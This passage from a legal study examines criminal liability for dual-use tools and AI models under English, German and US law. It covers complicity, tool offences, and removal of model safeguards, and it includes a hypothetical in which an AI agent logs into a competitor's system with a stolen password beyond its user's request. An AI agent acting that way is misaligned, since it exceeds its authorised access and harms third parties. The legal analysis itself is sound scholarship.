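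The courts had to decide whose purpose counted, since programs have none of their own. The manager of a security company, a university teacher and a private computer user brought complaints to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints, reasoning that the three faced no real risk of prosecution. In its reasons, it read the section narrowly. The section covers a program only if someone developed or altered it intending that people use it for these crimes, and if that intention is visible from the outside, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal use. It does not cover a program that is merely suitable for crime, even if it is particularly suitable.

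The court also considered real malware, which security companies collect to study. Such a program may well have a criminal purpose, but a tester who obtains it is not preparing a crime and so lacks the intention the offence requires. Under German law, then, no one commits the offence by handling a program that has no criminal purpose, or by handling any program without intending to prepare a crime.

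One drawback of this approach is that a hacker who downloads an ordinary scanner to prepare a break-in does not commit the German tool offence, because the scanner's developer had a lawful purpose, though in England he commits the obtaining offence. Section 202c also does not cover a dealer who sells the same scanner to a customer he knows to be a criminal, so German prosecutors would have to rely on complicity.

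### American tests for dual-use things

American federal law has no general offence of supplying hacking programs, although it punishes trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud. Congress and the Supreme Court have created several tests for dual-use tools in related areas of law.

Section 2512 of title 18 of the United States Code, which dates from 1968, sets a prison sentence of up to five years for anyone who makes, possesses or sells a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The Senate committee behind the law gave the example of a microphone disguised as a martini olive. It added that a device is not prohibited merely because it is small or because someone could adapt it for eavesdropping. The section therefore does not prohibit an ordinary tape recorder, even if its owner is a spy. The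 section can apply to software. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, a telephone app that secretly monitored calls and messages, and paid a fine of $500,000.

The "primarily useful" test depends on what a tool's design is good for, whereas the treaties' test depends on what someone designed the tool to do. A developer who builds a hidden recorder for an innocent reason can still produce something primarily useful for eavesdropping.

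Section 1201 of title 17, passed in 1998, bans trafficking in tools that break the digital locks on copyright works. A tool is unlawful if its maker designed it primarily to break such locks, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from breaking them, or if the seller knowingly markets it for that use. Breaches are crimes only when they are wilful and for commercial advantage or private gain.

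The prosecution of ElcomSoft, a Russian company, shows why a statute's definition of the forbidden use matters. The company's program removed restrictions from electronic books, and its defenders pointed out that a buyer might want to make a backup copy or have a computer read the text aloud. In 2002 a federal court in California held that the program was still banned, because the forbidden use was removing the restrictions, whatever the buyer's purpose. The jury nevertheless acquitted the company, since the prosecution also had to prove that it had acted wilfully.

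The most permissive test comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder over copying by its customers. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that selling a copying device does not make the seller liable for infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. Because the device need only be capable of such uses, a seller can rely on *Sony* even if many customers break the law. *Sony* was a civil copyright case, so it can serve as a model for legislators but is not a defence to a hacking charge.

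### One scanner under five tests

The table applies these tests to a free network scanner that many businesses use. The American tests concern eavesdropping, lock-breaking and infringement, so the table replaces these with unauthorised access to computers. It covers only the tool and its supplier. A person who intends to hack with the scanner may still commit a different offence.

| Test | Source | What decides the result | Result for the scanner |
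|---|---|---|---|
| Likely use | Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(2) | What the supplier believes users will do | Uncertain. Outside the offence if "likely" refers to each copy, inside it if one expected misuse is enough |
| Primary purpose | Budapest Convention, article 6; UN convention, article 11 | What somebody designed or adapted it to do | Not covered, because its developer made it to map networks |
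| Primarily useful | 18 USC 2512 | What its design makes it mainly good for | Probably not covered, because administrators benefit from the same features as hackers |
| Limited other commercial use | 17 USC 1201 | Whether it has commercially significant uses apart from the forbidden one | Not covered, though a new free scanner with few business users would be less safe |
| Capable of substantial lawful use | *Sony v. Universal* | Whether it could have significant lawful uses | Clearly not covered |

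The established scanner does well under every test except likely use. The case is harder if someone adds a feature that tries a list of stolen passwords on every machine the scanner finds. A criminal would value that feature, but so would a security firm whose client has asked it to check whether staff reuse leaked passwords. Under the primary-purpose test, the result would depend on evidence of why the programmer added the feature, such as messages, advertisements and the choice of customers. Under *Sony*, the altered scanner would probably still be allowed, because paid testing is a substantial lawful use. The seller of the Titanium Stresser might have made a similar argument, since a website's owner could use it to test the site. This suggests that *Sony* is too generous a test for the criminal law to adopt unchanged.

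A general-purpose AI model resembles the established scanner. Tests based on primary purpose or main usefulness would not cover it, but the likely-use test would put its developer in the same position as the developer with 100,000 downloads. The primary-purpose test would cover a model that someone has fine-tuned for a single criminal task. A model stripped of its safeguards is not tailored to any one crime and is closer to the scanner with the extra feature. As in the ElcomSoft case, the result may depend on whether the statute names the removal as the forbidden use, or only the crimes that removal makes easier.

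## Liability of a supplier for the user's crime

Instead of charging a tool offence, prosecutors may hold the supplier of a dangerous program responsible for the act offence that a user commits with it. Under English law, complicity makes the supplier guilty of the user's crime once the user has committed it. The Serious Crime Act 2007 adds offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which a supplier can commit even if the user never goes ahead. Both routes cover almost any kind of help, so Parliament does not have to define a prohibited object. However, it is hard to prove what the supplier intended or believed about the user's future conduct.

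### Complicity in English law

Section 8 of the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 allows the courts to try and punish anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a serious offence as if they had committed it. Someone who supplies the gun for a bank robbery is guilty of robbery, even if they are at home when it happens. But if nobody robs the bank or tries to, the supplier is not liable as an accomplice.

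The leading case on the mental element is *R v Jogee* (2016). Jogee stood outside a house in Leicester, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement, while his companion Hirsi confronted a man inside and stabbed him to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in the attack realising that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm. That direction followed a rule about thirty years old, which the UK Supreme Court held was wrong. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and must know any existing facts that make the conduct criminal. Foreseeing that someone may commit the crime is evidence of that intention, sometimes strong evidence, but a jury may not treat foresight as intention itself.

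A supplier can intend to help with a crime without wanting it to happen. The court gave the example of someone who supplies a weapon to a man who has no lawful purpose in having it. If the supplier intends to give the man the means to commit a crime, the supplier can be guilty even if he does not care whether the man uses the weapon. Nor does he have to know exactly which crime the man will commit. In a case from Northern Ireland, Maxwell guided a car to a country inn, knowing that the men in it planned a violent attack but not what form it would take. The House of Lords upheld his convictions over the bomb they planted, including one for possessing it, so a person can be an accomplice to a tool offence as well as to an act offence.

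*National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958) applied these principles to ordinary business. A weighbridge operator employed by the Board told a lorry driver that his load of coal was too heavy, but gave him a ticket and let him drive away. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding and abetting the driver's offence. Mr Justice Devlin said that someone who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he is "interested only in the cash profit".

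The weighbridge operator knew which lorry was overloaded and what the driver was about to do. A developer who sells an adapter to a customer who has said he wants it for making abuse images has similar knowledge, but one who posts a general-purpose model for anyone to download does not. Under *Jogee*, help can also be so distant from a crime in time, place or circumstances that it would be unrealistic to say it assisted the crime. But the prosecution does not have to prove that the help made a difference, so it is no defence that the user could easily have found another model.

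### Encouraging or assisting a crime that may never happen

Until 2008 a person who assisted a crime without encouraging it committed no offence if the crime never took place. The Law Commission called this a "major defect" of the common law. Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 replaced the offence of incitement with three offences, which apply whether or not anyone commits the crime the accused expected.

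Sections 44, 45 and 46 each require an act capable of encouraging or assisting crime. Under section 44 the accused must intend to encourage or assist an offence, and it is not enough that the encouragement or assistance was a foreseeable consequence of his act. Section 45 instead requires him to believe that someone will commit the offence and that his act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers an accused who believes that someone will commit at least one of several offences but does not know which.

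Suppose a man sells an adapter for making abuse images, and the police arrest the buyer before he loads it. The seller is not an accomplice to creating an image, because no image exists. But he is guilty under section 45 if he believed the buyer would create one, and faces the same maximum sentence as someone who creates one.

That can make the 2007 Act much harsher than a tool offence. In *R v Mark Watling* (2012), the accused had imported large quantities of benzocaine, a local anaesthetic with ordinary medical uses, and supplied it to be mixed with cocaine. The Court of Appeal approved a starting point of 15 years in prison for six counts under section 45. Supplying a hacking tool under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act carries at most two years in prison.

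Another benzocaine case, *S & H v R* (2011), addressed how much a supplier must know. Two people accused of supplying cutting agents to drug dealers argued that section 46 was too vague to be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and said that a supplier need not know who will commit the offence, who the victim will be, or even that the conduct is criminal. However, it rejected the prosecution's argument that believing an offence *might* follow was enough, because the section uses the word "will". The court later disagreed with part of this judgment, holding in *Regina v Sadique (Omar)* (2013) that one charge under section 46 may cover several offences.

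In *Omar Scott v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), Scott had exchanged calls and texts with a prisoner who had an illegal mobile phone. The High Court held that section 45 can apply to encouraging an offence that is still going on, such as possession. On that reasoning, someone who provides customer support for a prohibited program might be encouraging the customer to keep it.

A person has a defence if he acted reasonably in the circumstances as he knew them or reasonably believed them to be, but the burden of proving this is on him. The court must consider the seriousness of the expected offence and the purpose for which he says he was acting. Sections 45 and 46 also do not apply to assisting someone else's offence of encouraging or assisting. If a developer sells training software to a man who makes adapters for abusers, prosecutors therefore could not rely on the adapter-maker's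 own section 45 offence, and would have to prove that the developer believed he was himself assisting the abusers.

A supplier can commit these offences from abroad if he knows or believes that the expected crime might take place wholly or partly in England or Wales.

### German law applied to AI providers

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the ordinary rules on assisting crime apply to providers of AI models. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user deliberately generates realistic sexual abuse images of children, and listed eleven properties of the model and its release that could vary. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the variations separately under German law, then met to resolve their disagreements.

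In the baseline scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and runs it on his own computer. The terms of use do not mention abuse images. The developer used state-of-the-art measures during training to prevent such images but has no control over the model after release. All four lawyers regarded the user as the main offender. The person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding him only if they acted intentionally, since negligence is not enough for this offence. German law does not impose criminal liability on companies, so the accused would be an individual, such as a researcher or a company's legal representative. In England, by contrast, the Coal Board itself was convicted in *Gamble*.

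German law counts conditional intent as a form of intention. A person has it if he recognises that his act may result in a crime and accepts that risk. This is easier to prove than the intention that *Jogee* requires. Under the German test, many of the variations matter mainly as evidence of what the provider foresaw and accepted.

Safeguards affect the supplier's liability most directly. The lawyers thought a case of aiding unlikely if state-of-the-art measures reduce the risk to a level the criminal law tolerates. Absent or outdated measures may show that the provider consciously accepted the risk. The measures must be up to date when the user gains access to the model. For a downloadable model, that is the moment of download, not the date of publication, so a researcher who leaves a model in a public archive for years may face a growing risk of liability without doing anything further.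 For a hosted model, the measures must be up to date at every request.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosting because the provider keeps control of the model. But a provider that hosts a model is also more likely to learn of abuse and have to act. It may be liable if it knowingly leaves illegal images in place, although storing users' images does not automatically make it liable. A provider that knowingly sells data containing illegal images could be guilty of distribution as a main offender.

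If a third party alters the model before the user gets it, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. The original developer is further from the crime, so a case against them is harder to prove, though still possible. This suggests that someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result would be more exposed to liability than the original developer.

A general purpose, such as drawing furniture or people, makes no difference to proving the supplier's intent. A stated purpose that includes nudity can help to prove intent where other circumstances suggest misuse. If the purpose is to create abuse images, as with some adapters found on the darknet, the intent is clear.

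The lawyers found that a clause forbidding abuse images does not protect the provider, and that prosecutors may even use it as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. They reasoned that technical expertise could also count against a provider, because an expert cannot easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. The risk assessments that the EU's AI Act requires could have the same effect. A careful provider thus creates more evidence of foresight than a careless one. Effective safeguards partly offset this, since they are evidence that the provider did not simply accept the risk.

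The study is an informed prediction by four lawyers, and others may disagree. When they wrote it, they knew of no criminal proceedings against an AI provider, but they had a precedent for an unexpected prosecution. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had accessed abuse images through its internet service. A higher court overturned the decision the following year.

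### American cases on remote suppliers

The main American cases on remote suppliers are civil suits for damages rather than prosecutions, though some draw on criminal law.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies had known the group was using their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the companies had not consciously participated in the attack, because they had provided services to the general public and their recommendation systems had treated the group's material like any other.

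In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute gives manufacturers immunity from most such claims, with an exception for those who knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico tried to use the exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers, so the US Supreme Court had to apply criminal principles of complicity in a civil case.

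The Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers. Justice Kagan wrote that merchants are not accomplices merely because they know that some customers will misuse their goods. Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that to be an accomplice, a merchant must knowingly take steps to promote the crime. Mexico had also failed to identify the dealers who broke the law. Justice Jackson, quoted in Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit*, thought the suit's main flaw was that Mexico had not tied its claims to specific violations.

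Copyright law has separate rules. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use for infringement. Grokster's file-sharing software had lawful uses, which might have protected the company under the *Sony* test, but evidence suggested that Grokster had courted users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for piracy. The Court treated the fact that Grokster had made no effort to filter out pirated files as supporting evidence, but said that failure to filter would not be enough alone if the product had substantial lawful uses.

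*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) narrowed the rule further. A monitoring company had told Cox, an internet provider, of more than 160,000 instances of suspected infringement by its customers. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but music companies argued that it should have done more, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable, because a provider contributes to infringement only if it induces the infringement or sells a service tailored to it. Knowingly continuing to serve infringers is not enough. The law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly abandoned a test that appeal courts had used for over 50 years, which required only knowledge and a material contribution.

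After *Cox*, a provider who knows about a crime could still be guilty of assisting it. Criminal liability can be wider than civil liability. Devlin pointed out in *Gamble* that the seller of a gun could be an accomplice to murder without being liable for damages for the death, because English civil law does not recognise accomplices in the same way.

### When the supplier knows that some unknown user will offend

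Suppose a company is about to release an open-weight image model with good safeguards. Its safety team reports that some of the million expected users will certainly find a way to make abuse images. The directors believe the report and release the model.

In England, complicity would be difficult to prove. The directors foresaw the crimes, but foresight is only evidence of intention, and the safeguards are evidence that they lacked that intention. *Smith & Wesson* supports the same conclusion in the United States, because the company knows only that a fraction of users will offend. On the German study's analysis, the quality of the safeguards would probably protect the directors.

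The wording of section 45 is less favourable to the directors. Releasing the model is an act capable of assisting an offence, and they believe that somebody will commit one and that the model will help. According to *S & H*, they need not know who. A court could distinguish that case because the prosecution alleged that the suppliers had sold directly to drug dealers, whereas nearly all of the model's users are law-abiding. It could also read "the offence" in section 45 as a reasonably definite crime, not a statistical prediction. Otherwise, as with the word "likely" in section 3A, section 45 would cover suppliers of almost any popular dual-use tool. If the court adopted the wider reading, the directors would have to prove that releasing the model was reasonable.

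### When the model does most of the work

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks itself, for instance by browsing websites or writing and running programs. A user might tell an agent to break into a company's network and leave it to choose a machine, find a weakness and copy files.

English law applies a doctrine called innocent agency to people who commit crimes through others. In an 1840 case, a mother gave her baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a small child gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder as the main offender because the child was too young to be responsible. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues describe a similar German rule for someone who commits an offence by using another person as an instrument.

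Prosecutors do not need this doctrine against a user who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime. The agent is not a person in law, so the user is like someone who posts a letter bomb, however much of the work the device does. The supplier may then be an accomplice under the usual rules.

The case is harder when the user has no criminal purpose. Suppose he asks an AI agent to find a competitor's prices, and it logs in to the competitor's system with a stolen password. The user did not intend any unauthorised access, and the AI agent cannot be guilty of a crime. Since nobody has committed the hacking offence, the supplier cannot be an accomplice to it. If the supplier had secretly designed the AI agent to steal passwords, he could be the main offender, with the user as his innocent agent. But a supplier who only foresaw that the AI agent might misbehave would lack the necessary intention.

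The 2007 Act deals with part of this problem by letting the prosecution rely on the helper's own state of mind when the person expected to do the act would lack the required guilty mind. The prosecution must still prove that the helper expected an act amounting to an offence, and it is uncertain whether a court would count something a program does without its user's knowledge as such an act.

### The possessor and the indifferent publisher

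The neighbour who keeps an adapted program on his hard drive has not helped or encouraged anyone else to create an image, so these rules do not apply to him and only a possession offence would cover him.

A publisher who does not care how people use a model can also escape liability. Devlin's gun seller was indifferent too, but he knew what the buyer planned. Suppose a hobbyist removes an image model's safeguards, posts the weights online and gives little thought to who will download them. He does not intend to assist a crime, and if he believes only that someone might misuse the model, he lacks the belief that sections 45 and 46 require. He may be in a better legal position than the directors who studied the risk and concluded that misuse was certain. A tool offence could avoid that result by making liability depend on what he did to the model and what he knew about it, so the prosecution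 would not have to prove what he expected strangers to do.

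## Arguments for and against punishing people before harm is done

Someone who keeps or publishes a dangerous program may never have hurt anybody. A tool offence lets a court send that person to prison anyway. The argument for having such offences depends on five premises:

1. The harm that people could do with the tool is grave.
2. The tool makes the harm materially easier to do, or more frequent.
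3. If the police wait until somebody uses the tool, they will be too late or will never find out.
4. A ban would sacrifice little of lawful value.
5. The maker, possessor or supplier deserves punishment, so it is not enough to seize or regulate the tool.

The first four premises concern what a ban would achieve, and the last concerns what the accused has done. Duff and Marshall (2015) argue in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* that writers since John Stuart Mill have conflated these two concerns under the name "the harm principle". One version of the principle finds good reason to criminalise conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm to others, and the other if the conduct is itself harmful. Speed limits show the difference, because they prevent deaths even though some drivers who break them endanger nobody. Tool offences mostly rely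 on the first version. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but argue that coercion for this purpose needs its own limits.

### Grave harm at several removes

Appealing to grave harm is problematic because almost anything can contribute to it. A car, a map or a chemistry lesson might help a murderer. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, thinks the harm principle no longer restrains legislators much, because so many acts carry some risk that the actor or someone else will later do harm.

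Ferzan was reviewing *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), in which Simester and von Hirsch try to restore some limits. They want legislators to weigh the gravity and likelihood of the eventual harm against the social value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, and then check that a ban would not infringe rights such as privacy and free expression. They also require that the law could properly punish someone for causing the eventual harm directly. They reject the argument that drug use should be a crime because it undermines the work ethic, since laziness is not a crime. Husak's earlier *Overcriminalization* (2008) sets similar conditions, and also requires that the risk be substantial and that the prohibition actually reduce it.

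Creating sexual images of children easily meets the condition about the eventual harm, while helping pupils avoid their homework does not. But weighing gravity against likelihood sets no clear limit on what can be banned. A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths means the same expected number of deaths as a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death, so a sufficiently terrible harm can seem to justify banning things that will almost certainly never cause it. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on its other premises.

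### Whether making a tool harder to get reduces crime

A ban achieves little if criminals can switch to another tool. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from police action against booters, websites like Adam Mudd's Titanium Stresser that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used records from honeypots, which are decoy machines that attackers unwittingly use to bounce traffic at their victims. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and for seasonal changes such as school holidays, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. The attack totals that booters published fell at the same times.

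*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studthe effects of a larger operation that began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to the 48 largest booters. The researchers applied a similar model to four sets of attack records and counted visits to the seized websites. The table gives the worldwide results of both studies.

| Action | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration | Study |
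|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 domain names and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 49 domain names, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
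| US authorities seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | None | Vu and colleagues |

These figures are uncertain because neither team had a control group. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper bound. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined five months of traffic through a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found that the December 2018 seizures reduced attacks only temporarily, and one booter soon reopened at a new address.

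The market recovered because the booters were easy to replace. More than half of the websites seized in December 2022 came back, usually within a day, but they had 80–90% fewer visitors than before, and 23 of the 48 booters never returned. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters, or new methods of attack, accounted for the rest of the recovery.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the premise, that making a tool harder to find can cut its use by about a third for some weeks, or for longer if the action removes the place where customers look for it. The evidence does not show that a new offence would have this effect, since running a booter was already illegal in most countries. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases, and Mudd's sentencing is not among the five events that their model linked to a significant worldwide fall.

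People who want a copyable model file have to find a website that offers it, just as they do with a booter. The police or the site's owner can remove it from that site, as HackForums did with its booter market. But copies that people have already downloaded keep working, whereas a booter stops working when its servers go down.

Mirai, a program for taking over poorly secured devices and using them in attacks, is a closer comparison. Its source code appeared on HackForums on 30 September 2016, apparently because its author feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later, an attack using Mirai disrupted Twitter, Netflix and other popular sites. The police eventually caught three men who had written and used Mirai, but by then anyone could get the code. Fear of prosecution may have helped to spread it. Vu and colleagues found a similar, smaller case in which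 a booter's operator responded to the seizures by offering its source code for sale.

### Acting before anyone uses the tool

Waiting for a harmful act is risky when an AI model can produce an image within seconds of a request. But if the police intervene earlier, they rely on a prediction, and the person might have changed their mind.

Ferzan discusses a man called Bob who buys burglar's tools, intending to break into someone's home. Simester and von Hirsch think it wrong to forbid harmless conduct merely because it may tempt someone to do harm later, since this treats an adult like a child who cannot control himself. Ferzan asks why this objection should disappear once Bob intends to commit a crime, since he can still decide not to go through with it. She quotes Andrew Ashworth, who raises the same concern about punishing early steps towards a crime and says people should have the chance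 to draw back, "whether through repentance or failure of courage". He also warns that such laws give the police considerable power over individuals.

Ferzan responds by distinguishing between stopping Bob and punishing him. A person may defend himself before an attacker strikes, because the attacker has given him good reason to expect a blow. Similarly, once Bob has acted on his plan, he cannot complain if others stop him because they expect him to carry it out. This justifies arresting Bob or taking away his crowbar, but it does not show that he deserves prison.

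Possession is also hard to detect, because the police cannot see a man keeping a model at home any more than they can see him generating images with it. A possession offence would help them mainly when they already had his computer for another reason and found the model on it, but could not prove that he had used it.

In *Policing Possession*, Dubber argues that American possession offences are so easy to detect and prove that they have replaced vagrancy laws as a way to remove people the authorities consider dangerous. New York had at least 153 possession offences, and one in five of the prison or jail sentences its courts imposed in 1998 was for possession. His examples mostly concern drugs and guns, which officers can find by searching a pocket or a car. An AI model is harder to find, but once the police have the disk it is stored on, possession is much easier to prove than a plan to use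 the model. Prosecutors may therefore charge possession when they suspect something worse but cannot prove it. Requiring proof of criminal intent would reduce this risk, but it would also let some dangerous people go free.

### Honest people whom a ban would cover

Even a well-drafted ban will cover some people who pose no danger, such as a researcher testing filters or someone who kept a strange file out of curiosity. The loss of lawful value therefore includes the loss to these honest owners as well as the loss of the tool's usefulness.

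Simester and von Hirsch defend broad rules of this kind, using speed limits as an example. Legislators cannot write a rule that fits every driver, and drivers often misjudge what is safe. Everyone benefits from the rule, so opting out is selfish. Other road users also rely on it, so even a skilled driver creates danger by ignoring the limit. Ferzan finds none of these reasons sufficient. Difficulty in drafting does not justify punishing a person whom everyone knows to be harmless, just as the wish to convict more guilty people does not justify lowering the standard of proof. The argument about reliance also applies to little other than road use.

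The argument that possessing a tool makes other people's behaviour more dangerous applies poorly to software. A researcher who keeps a dangerous model on a secure machine has no such effect. A better defence of prohibition is that it can have exceptions. Parliament can authorise particular laboratories, provide a defence for testing or require criminal intent. Each exception narrows the offence, but honest people must still rely on officials to grant permission or on a jury to believe them.

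Simester and von Hirsch also judge products by their "core function". Cars have legitimate uses and military flamethrowers do not, so legislators may treat supplying a flamethrower as helping with its harmful use. In borderline cases, the prosecution should also have to prove that the supplier intended a criminal use. Under this test, an adapter trained to produce abuse images is like the flamethrower, while a general-purpose image model is like the car. So are most safeguard-stripped models, if their users want them mainly for lawful purposes.

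### Whether the possessor or supplier deserves punishment

Even if a ban would reduce grave harm and have few drawbacks, punishing the supplier might still be unjust, because the harm happens only if somebody else chooses to cause it. Criminal lawyers call this a remote harm. Baker (2007), in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, gives the example of passive begging, which some people argue attracts criminals by making a district look unpoliced. Baker objects to punishing beggars for crimes that strangers may choose to commit.

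Simester and von Hirsch also start from the idea that people are responsible only for their own actions. They would punish someone for a remote harm only if that person is "normatively involved" in the other person's choice to cause it. Urging a crime, advising on how to commit it and supplying something whose core function is harmful all count as involvement, but doing something that others may imitate does not. This test covers the seller of an abuse adapter, but probably not the hobbyist who publishes a general model with its safeguards removed and doesn't care who downloads it.

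Ferzan thinks this is too generous to people who knowingly create opportunities for crime. She quotes the philosopher Michael Moore, who denies that anyone has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes. Someone who leaves a weapon lying about, knowing that another person may use it, can be at fault without wanting anything bad to happen. Her test is whether he took an unjustified risk with other people's safety, though she admits that this moves the problem rather than solving it. The test could cover the indifferent hobbyist, depending on how likely misuse was and how good his reason was for publishing.

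*Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, by Duff, distinguishes attacks from endangerment. An attack is intended to injure someone's interests, so from the attacker's point of view it fails if no injury follows. Endangerment creates a risk as a side effect of doing something else, and the person responsible can be relieved if nothing happens. A man who keeps an adapter because he means to make abuse images is preparing an attack, while a hobbyist who carelessly posts the same adapter is at most endangering others. If one offence covers both, it should at least allow very different sentences.

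Ashworth goes further and considers many risk-based possession offences unfair. He makes exceptions for offences that require proof of a further criminal intent and for those that punish a failure to keep a dangerous object safe. The second exception covers a laboratory that leaves poison in an unlocked cupboard. It might also cover a company that trained a dangerous model for testing and left it on an open server, because the company would be at fault for its own carelessness.

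The remaining objection is that a milder measure might work just as well. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that warned young people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, though its effect wore off after the adverts stopped. Warning people that something is illegal requires a law against it, but that law can prohibit the attacks themselves. The adverts' success is therefore a reason to warn potential users, but not in itself a reason to imprison people for possessing tools.

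Seizure and regulation have weaknesses too. Seizing a computer does little to stop someone who can download the same file again. Licensing works for laboratories and companies that regulators can find, but an anonymous uploader will not apply for a licence, and the system needs penalties for those who ignore it. These are good reasons for some offence of supply. The case for imprisoning someone for possession alone is much weaker unless they have a criminal purpose.

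### Reverse burdens and the presumption of innocence

Drafters often try to protect honest owners by giving them a defence that they must prove. This can defeat the point of the defence. If possessing a thing is wrong only when the owner knows what it is, a law that makes him prove his ignorance presumes the fact that makes him blameworthy.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, but the courts do not treat every reverse burden as a breach. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man who had carried two kilograms of cocaine in a bag said he had not known that the bag contained drugs. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 required him to prove that he neither believed nor suspected this, nor had reason to suspect it. He faced a possible life sentence. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought it disproportionate to make him prove this on the balance of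 probabilities. They read the Act as imposing only an evidential burden, which means the accused must point to enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove his account beyond reasonable doubt. Lambert's conviction stood because his trial took place before the Human Rights Act came into force.

In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the defendant had been in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. The law gave him a defence if he proved that there was no likelihood of his driving in that state. The House of Lords upheld the full burden of proof because a drunk person in charge of a car is already a danger and knows better than anyone whether he was going to drive. In a case decided at the same time, about membership of a banned terrorist organisation, the judges reduced the defendant's burden of proof to an evidential one by three to two, because a person who had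 joined before the ban and done nothing since might have been unable to prove it, and the maximum sentence was ten years.

The two decisions suggest that the fairness of a reverse burden depends on what the prosecution has already proved, how hard it would be for an innocent person to prove the rest, and how long he could spend in prison. A researcher accused of having a prohibited model can produce a contract and a research plan, so the burden of proving that the work was authorised is fairly light. Somebody who downloaded 200 files and never opened most of them would find it very hard to prove that he had not looked at them. An evidential burden would be fairer to him and would still prevent defendants from raising fanciful excuses without evidence, which is the main practical reason for a reverse burden. The same considerations apply to the defences in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

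### A nerve agent, a kitchen knife and a copyable file

A nerve agent satisfies all five premises. A tiny amount can kill, few other things are as effective, and the police cannot wait for somebody to release it. Only a few laboratories need it, for example to develop antidotes, and the state can authorise them individually. A private person who knowingly keeps some also endangers others, even if they never decide to attack. In 2018 Dawn Sturgess died in Wiltshire after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the nerve agent Novichok and she sprayed herself from it. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, possessing a chemical weapon carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

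A kitchen knife satisfies the first three premises about as well as many prohibited weapons do. People kill with kitchen knives, a knife makes killing easier, and a stabbing takes seconds. It fails the fourth because almost every household uses one lawfully, and the fifth because owning one is not a sign of bad character. This is why liability under the 1953 and 1988 Acts depends on where a person carries it and why.

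The case for punishing possession of a model file depends on what the model does. A model fine-tuned to make sexual images of children makes a grave harm easier and has almost no lawful use outside a few testing projects. Unlike a nerve agent, though, it cannot hurt anyone by accident, because it does nothing until a person runs it. The moral case for punishing its possessor therefore depends more on what he knew and intended. A general model without safeguards is closer to a knife, because it has many lawful users.

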